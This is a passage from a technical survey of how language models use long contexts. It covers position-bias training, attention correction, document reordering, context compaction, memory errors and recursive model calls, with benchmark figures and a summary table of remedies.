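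If models neglect the middle of a prompt because training seldom rewarded them for using it, they should improve with practice on questions whose answers could be anywhere in the prompt. An, Ma and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that developed STRING, tested this idea in *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*. They suspected that ordinary training favours both ends of the context, because nearby text contributes most to predicting the next token and chat training puts the most influential instructions at the start.

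One training method cut news articles into segments of about 128 tokens and had GPT-4-Turbo write a question about one segment. It then put that segment at a random place among unrelated ones, in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Other questions required facts from two or more segments, which could end up far apart. The training set had 1.4 million of these long examples, plus 350,000 short ones to preserve the model's other abilities.

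Training Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on this set raised its average score on three retrieval tasks from 47.3 to 85.9 and reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from 56.2 points to 13.9. In these tasks, each about 32,000 tokens long, the model had to find a sentence from a fragment of it, a function's name from a line of its code, and a database entry from its ID. GPT-4-Turbo scored 79.0 on the same tasks, with a gap of 32.1 points. The training barely changed Mistral's accuracy on MMLU's short exam questions.

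Gains on more realistic tasks were uneven. The average score over nine long-document tasks rose from 30.6 to 39.9, but much of this gain came from questions that, like many of the training questions, require combining facts from several documents. The score on one such set, HotpotQA, rose from 42.4 to 62.1. The score on questions about whole stories rose from 23.5 to 26.9, and scores on three summarisation tasks rose by half a point or less.

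The training took about 300 GPU-days and, judging by the mix of lengths, about 25 billion tokens. A smaller training run might have done nearly as well, since the gap between positions was 14.3 points with a fifth of the data and a RoPE base ten times larger. It's unclear how much the random placement contributed, because the new model, unlike the original Mistral, was trained on more than a million exercises in using long texts.

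### Continued training on long documents

*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, a Tencent study of Hunyuan-A13B, suggests that training on ordinary long documents can also improve a model's use of the middle of its context, without any specially placed questions. The study tracked the model over 200 billion tokens of further training, which extended its context window from 32,000 tokens to 64,000. Three quarters of the training text consisted of documents longer than 32,000 tokens, mostly web pages, books, scientific papers and code.

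Early in this training, the model was weak on answers placed 30% to 80% of the way through long inputs, but it improved as training continued. The usual needle score, which only counts right answers, was nearly perfect after 20 billion tokens and stayed at 100% from 50 billion. But perplexity on the answers kept falling until about 150 billion tokens, and the score on RULER's question-answering tasks rose from 68.7 to a peak of 79.4 at 100 billion. A developer who relied on the needle score could therefore have stopped training too early.

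The team also lengthened the text before the hidden sentence but kept that sentence 16,000 tokens from the end, so the distance to the evidence stayed the same. The extra text raised the early model's perplexity on the answer, but had much less effect after further training.

Most of the attention heads that copy text from earlier in the prompt already existed before the training, which mainly made them better at copying. Of the 30 strongest at the start, 24 were still among the top 30 after the first 20 billion tokens, and the list changed even less after that.

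This remedy used a larger model and about eight times as many tokens as the Mistral experiment. The question in the needle test also repeats the opening words of the hidden sentence, so the result does little to show whether the model can find evidence that shares no words with the question.

### Subtracting position bias from attention

In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024; a different team from RULER's) corrected the attention of trained models instead of retraining them. They first examined cases where Vicuna-7B answered wrongly when the document containing the answer was the tenth of twenty. The wrong answers often drew on whichever document came first, even after the team shuffled the documents. In 74% of these cases, the document most similar to the model's answer was in the half that received more attention.

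They assumed that the average attention per token in document *x* at position *k* is the sum of the document's relevance and a bias that depends only on position:

$$\text{Attn}(x,k) = \text{rel}(x) + \text{bias}(k)$$

To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy document in each position in turn and measured its attention. Subtracting this gives

$$\text{rel}(x) = \text{Attn}(x,k) - \text{Attn}(\text{dummy},k) + \text{rel}(\text{dummy})$$

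The last term is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. In the upper half of the model's layers, the method then redistributes attention among the documents in proportion to $e^{\text{rel}(x)/t}$, with *t* set to 0.00005, and leaves the total unchanged.

Suppose the first document gets an average attention of 0.0005 per token and the tenth gets 0.0003, while the dummy gets 0.0004 in the first position and 0.0001 in the tenth. Subtracting the dummy's attention leaves 0.0001 for the first document and 0.0002 for the tenth. The tenth now counts as more relevant, and its tokens receive $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as much attention as those of the first.

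The simple sum is only an approximation, but it worked well for finding the right document. When that document was in the middle of twenty, ranking by raw attention put it in the top three 21% of the time, where guessing would give 15%. Ranking by corrected attention did so 68% of the time. The effect on answers was smaller. These are accuracies with 20 documents, before and after the correction:

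| Questions | Model | Answer in 1st | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed into Google | Vicuna-7B | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| | Tulu-2-7B | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| About invented people | Vicuna-7B | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
| | Tulu-2-7B | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

The correction raised accuracy by 8 to 15 points when the answer was in the middle. On the Google questions, however, it lowered Vicuna's accuracy by 5.5 points when the answer came first, the position the model's bias had favoured. It also needs an extra run of the model for each document position, and access to the attention weights, which users of commercial models don't have.

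Hsieh and colleagues tested only these two small models, so it is unclear whether the method would help a model whose accuracy barely changes with the answer's position. If accuracy varies by only two or three points, evening out the positions can't gain more than that. But the method also concentrates attention on the documents that seem most relevant, which could help against distractors anywhere in the prompt. This may be why Vicuna gained 8.6 points on the questions about invented people when the answer came last, which was already its best position.

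It could also do harm if the model has learned to work with its uneven attention.

### Reordering and retrieval

Moving the documents is simpler than changing the attention. The ones that seem most relevant go at the start or end of the prompt. Hsieh and colleagues tried a version that ranks documents by how likely the model is to generate the question from them. On the Google questions with 20 documents, this raised Vicuna's average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.9%, more than the attention correction did (58.1%). But it lowered Tulu's from 46.3% to 43.9%, while the correction raised it to 53.9%. Combining the two gave Vicuna 62.2%, higher than either method alone, but gave Tulu 47.3%, lower than the correction alone.

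Reordering documents helps little if a model uses all positions equally well, but retrieval can still help because it leaves out most documents, which removes distractors and shortens the prompt. Chroma's test on chat histories showed how much that can help. The recite-then-solve method of Du and colleagues is similar, but the model itself picks out the relevant text. Both approaches fail if the selected text doesn't include the evidence.

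### Compaction

An agent's context grows as it works, so a developer can't select all of it in advance. The harness, the program that runs the agent, usually waits until the context window is nearly full before compacting the older history into a summary.

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic compaction with letting the model decide when to compact and what to summarise. Automatic compaction ran when the context reached 80% of its limit, and it kept the original instructions and the ten latest events word for word. When the model managed compaction itself, it could also reopen the original text from an archive. The main test had 90 questions about US government finances, with context limits from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

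With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 21% of the questions correctly under automatic compaction and 56% when it managed its own context. Kimi K3 gained only two points from doing so, but it processed 41% fewer input tokens. The advantage shrank as the limit grew. Claude Opus 5.5 edited its context in only 4% of tasks, and at small limits it did worse than with automatic compaction. When warned that space was running out, it usually gave an answer instead of making room. The researchers used small limits to imitate longer tasks, so the results may not apply to an agent that fills a million-token window.

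Some models also compacted too early. In the main test, the models had instructions to wait until the context was 85% full. Without those instructions, Kimi typically began compacting at 29% of a 128,000-token limit, and at limits of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction.

A shorter context doesn't always take less computation, because most software can reuse stored keys and values only up to the first change in the prompt and has to recompute everything after it. In a trial with Qwen3.6-27B, Devoto and colleagues also reused the stored values for unchanged text after the edit. This saved 4% to 15% of the computation for reading each prompt, with no measurable change in accuracy.

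*Context Language Models* (Shao and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's context as a file that the model can edit in any way. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions, existing models were 11.4% more accurate with this method than with the best earlier ones and needed 21.5% less computation.

### When a summary is worse than no memory

Summaries often leave out something the model later needs. GPT-6.1 Sol went back to the archive after 19% of its compactions. Without an archive, a summary can preserve a mistake and leave out the information needed to correct it.

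Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested this with problems such as finding the total price of 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. The correct total is $46, but a planted note gave the pens subtotal as $27, which led the model to answer $55. A new session then began with only a short memory of the first, and the user pointed out that the pens subtotal was wrong.

If the memory held only the wrong total, no model could recover the right one. Four of the eight models tested did worse with this memory than with an empty one. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 always declined to answer when the memory was empty, but when it held the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok 57%. The other four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined in both cases.

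But those four could decline only because the format allowed it. When Kwon required a number, as many software tools do, the four returned the old wrong total 72% to 100% of the time. With an empty memory they never gave that number, although any number they gave was also wrong. A new random error is easier to notice than an old one that agrees with the agent's other notes.

Notes that kept the prices and quantities but dropped the total fixed the problem without a longer memory. With handmade notes of this kind, Llama and Grok recovered the right answer at least 99% of the time. When a weak model wrote the notes from a one-line instruction, recovery fell to between 49% and 88%. The method also requires source material short enough to keep, such as a list of prices rather than forty sets of board minutes. The finding is about correcting errors, and a rough summary can still be more useful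 than nothing for other purposes.

### Calling the model on pieces of the prompt

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) avoids summaries by keeping the prompt outside the model's context. A program stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the prompt's length, its opening and instructions for reading parts of it. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and calls a language model on the pieces. The results stay in variables, and the model receives only a short extract of what its code prints. For the board minutes, the code might call a smaller model to list the financial commitments made at each meeting, then combine the forty lists.

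This table gives GPT-5's scores, with the average cost per question where the paper reports one:

| Task | Input tokens | Prompt read directly | Compaction | Coding agent, prompt in a file | Recursive calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about program code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 64.0 | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Research in 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 ($0.57) | 94.0 | 91.3 ($0.99) |
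| Classifying and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 52.0 | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| Finding matching pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 4.8 | 58.0 ($0.33) |

On the first two tasks, an ordinary coding agent did slightly better once the prompt was in a file, so recursion doesn't explain the gain there. Recursion matters more when the answer depends on nearly every entry. Without recursive calls, the same system scored 36.0 on the counting task and 43.9 on the pairs task. The comparison with compaction is a little unfair, because GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries while the stronger GPT-5-mini handled the recursive calls. The pairs task also had only 20 questions.

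The median run cost less than giving GPT-5 the prompt directly, but the average run cost more because of a few runs in which the model struggled. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, often wrote faulty code, and letting its calls make further calls lowered its score on the counting task from 48 to 26.

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) found that weaker models need training to benefit from recursive calls. Over eight sets of long tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 22.6 when it read the prompts directly and 15.3 with recursive calls. The stronger Qwen3.8-27B rose from 30.5 to 46.1 with recursive calls, and to 58.5 after training on examples of good strategies. In a separate experiment, models trained with recursion on short tasks could also handle versions 2 to 64 times longer. Each call received a short, familiar prompt, so the model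 didn't need training on long ones.

Recursion can also reduce the harm that a model's own growing history does to its performance. The researchers chained four tasks together, so that solving one revealed the next. Their trained model solved 97.5% of such tasks individually, so it would complete about 90% of the chains if failures were independent. It completed only 55% when it worked in one continuous context. Further training taught it to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself, which raised the completion rate to 77.5%. Suggesting that strategy in the prompt, without the further training, lowered the rate from 55% to 47%.

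### What agent builders do in late 2026

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) uses the term context engineering for choosing which tokens to give a model so that it behaves as intended. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, recalls that in late 2024 many developers hoped million-token windows would make this choice unnecessary, but they found that an error in the context could mislead an agent for a long time. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours in an old Pokémon game looking for tea to give a guard, even though the guard accepts tea only in the 2004 remake.

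Agent harnesses now usually combine several ways of keeping the context small. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, lists the standard ones in *New context engineering challenges in late 2026*. Harnesses summarise long histories, move large tool results out of the context, load detailed instructions and tool descriptions only when the agent needs them, and give separate jobs to subagents with their own contexts. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also let models call subagents from code, as recursive language models do. LangChain says that what an agent should remember, and when, is still an open problem.

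Because the effects of long context have different causes, a remedy for one may do nothing for another:

| Effect | Remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change when all positions shift | RoPE or ALiBi; random offsets in training | Gaps in the numbering still do harm |
| Padding moves the text to later positions | Numbering only real tokens | Has to apply in training too |
| Rounding errors at high positions | 32-bit arithmetic | Uses more memory; fast attention programs may still round |
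| Collapse when the first tokens leave the cache | Keeping the first few tokens | Doesn't bring back other dropped text |
| Distances beyond the training length | Position interpolation, YaRN or a larger RoPE base | Can lower scores on short texts |
| Distances rare in training | STRING; more training on long documents | STRING gives some distances the same number; training is expensive |
| Weaker use of the middle | Training with evidence at every depth; attention correction; reordering | Less to gain if the curve is already flat |
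| Documents processed before the question | Question at both ends of the prompt | Helps mainly with exact matches |
| Attention dilution | Scores that grow with length | Can't correct a wrong ranking |
| Irrelevant text | Retrieval; recite-then-solve | Fails if the selection misses the evidence |
| Input too long or too dense to read at once | Recursive calls | Unpredictable cost; weak models need training |
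| History that outgrows the window | Compaction, preferably with an archive | Can keep an error and lose its source |
| Earlier mistakes that lead to new ones | Trained reasoning; a fresh context for each subtask | Later steps may need the old context |
| Instructions that arrive in pieces | Restating them all in one message | Recovers only about half the loss in the same conversation |
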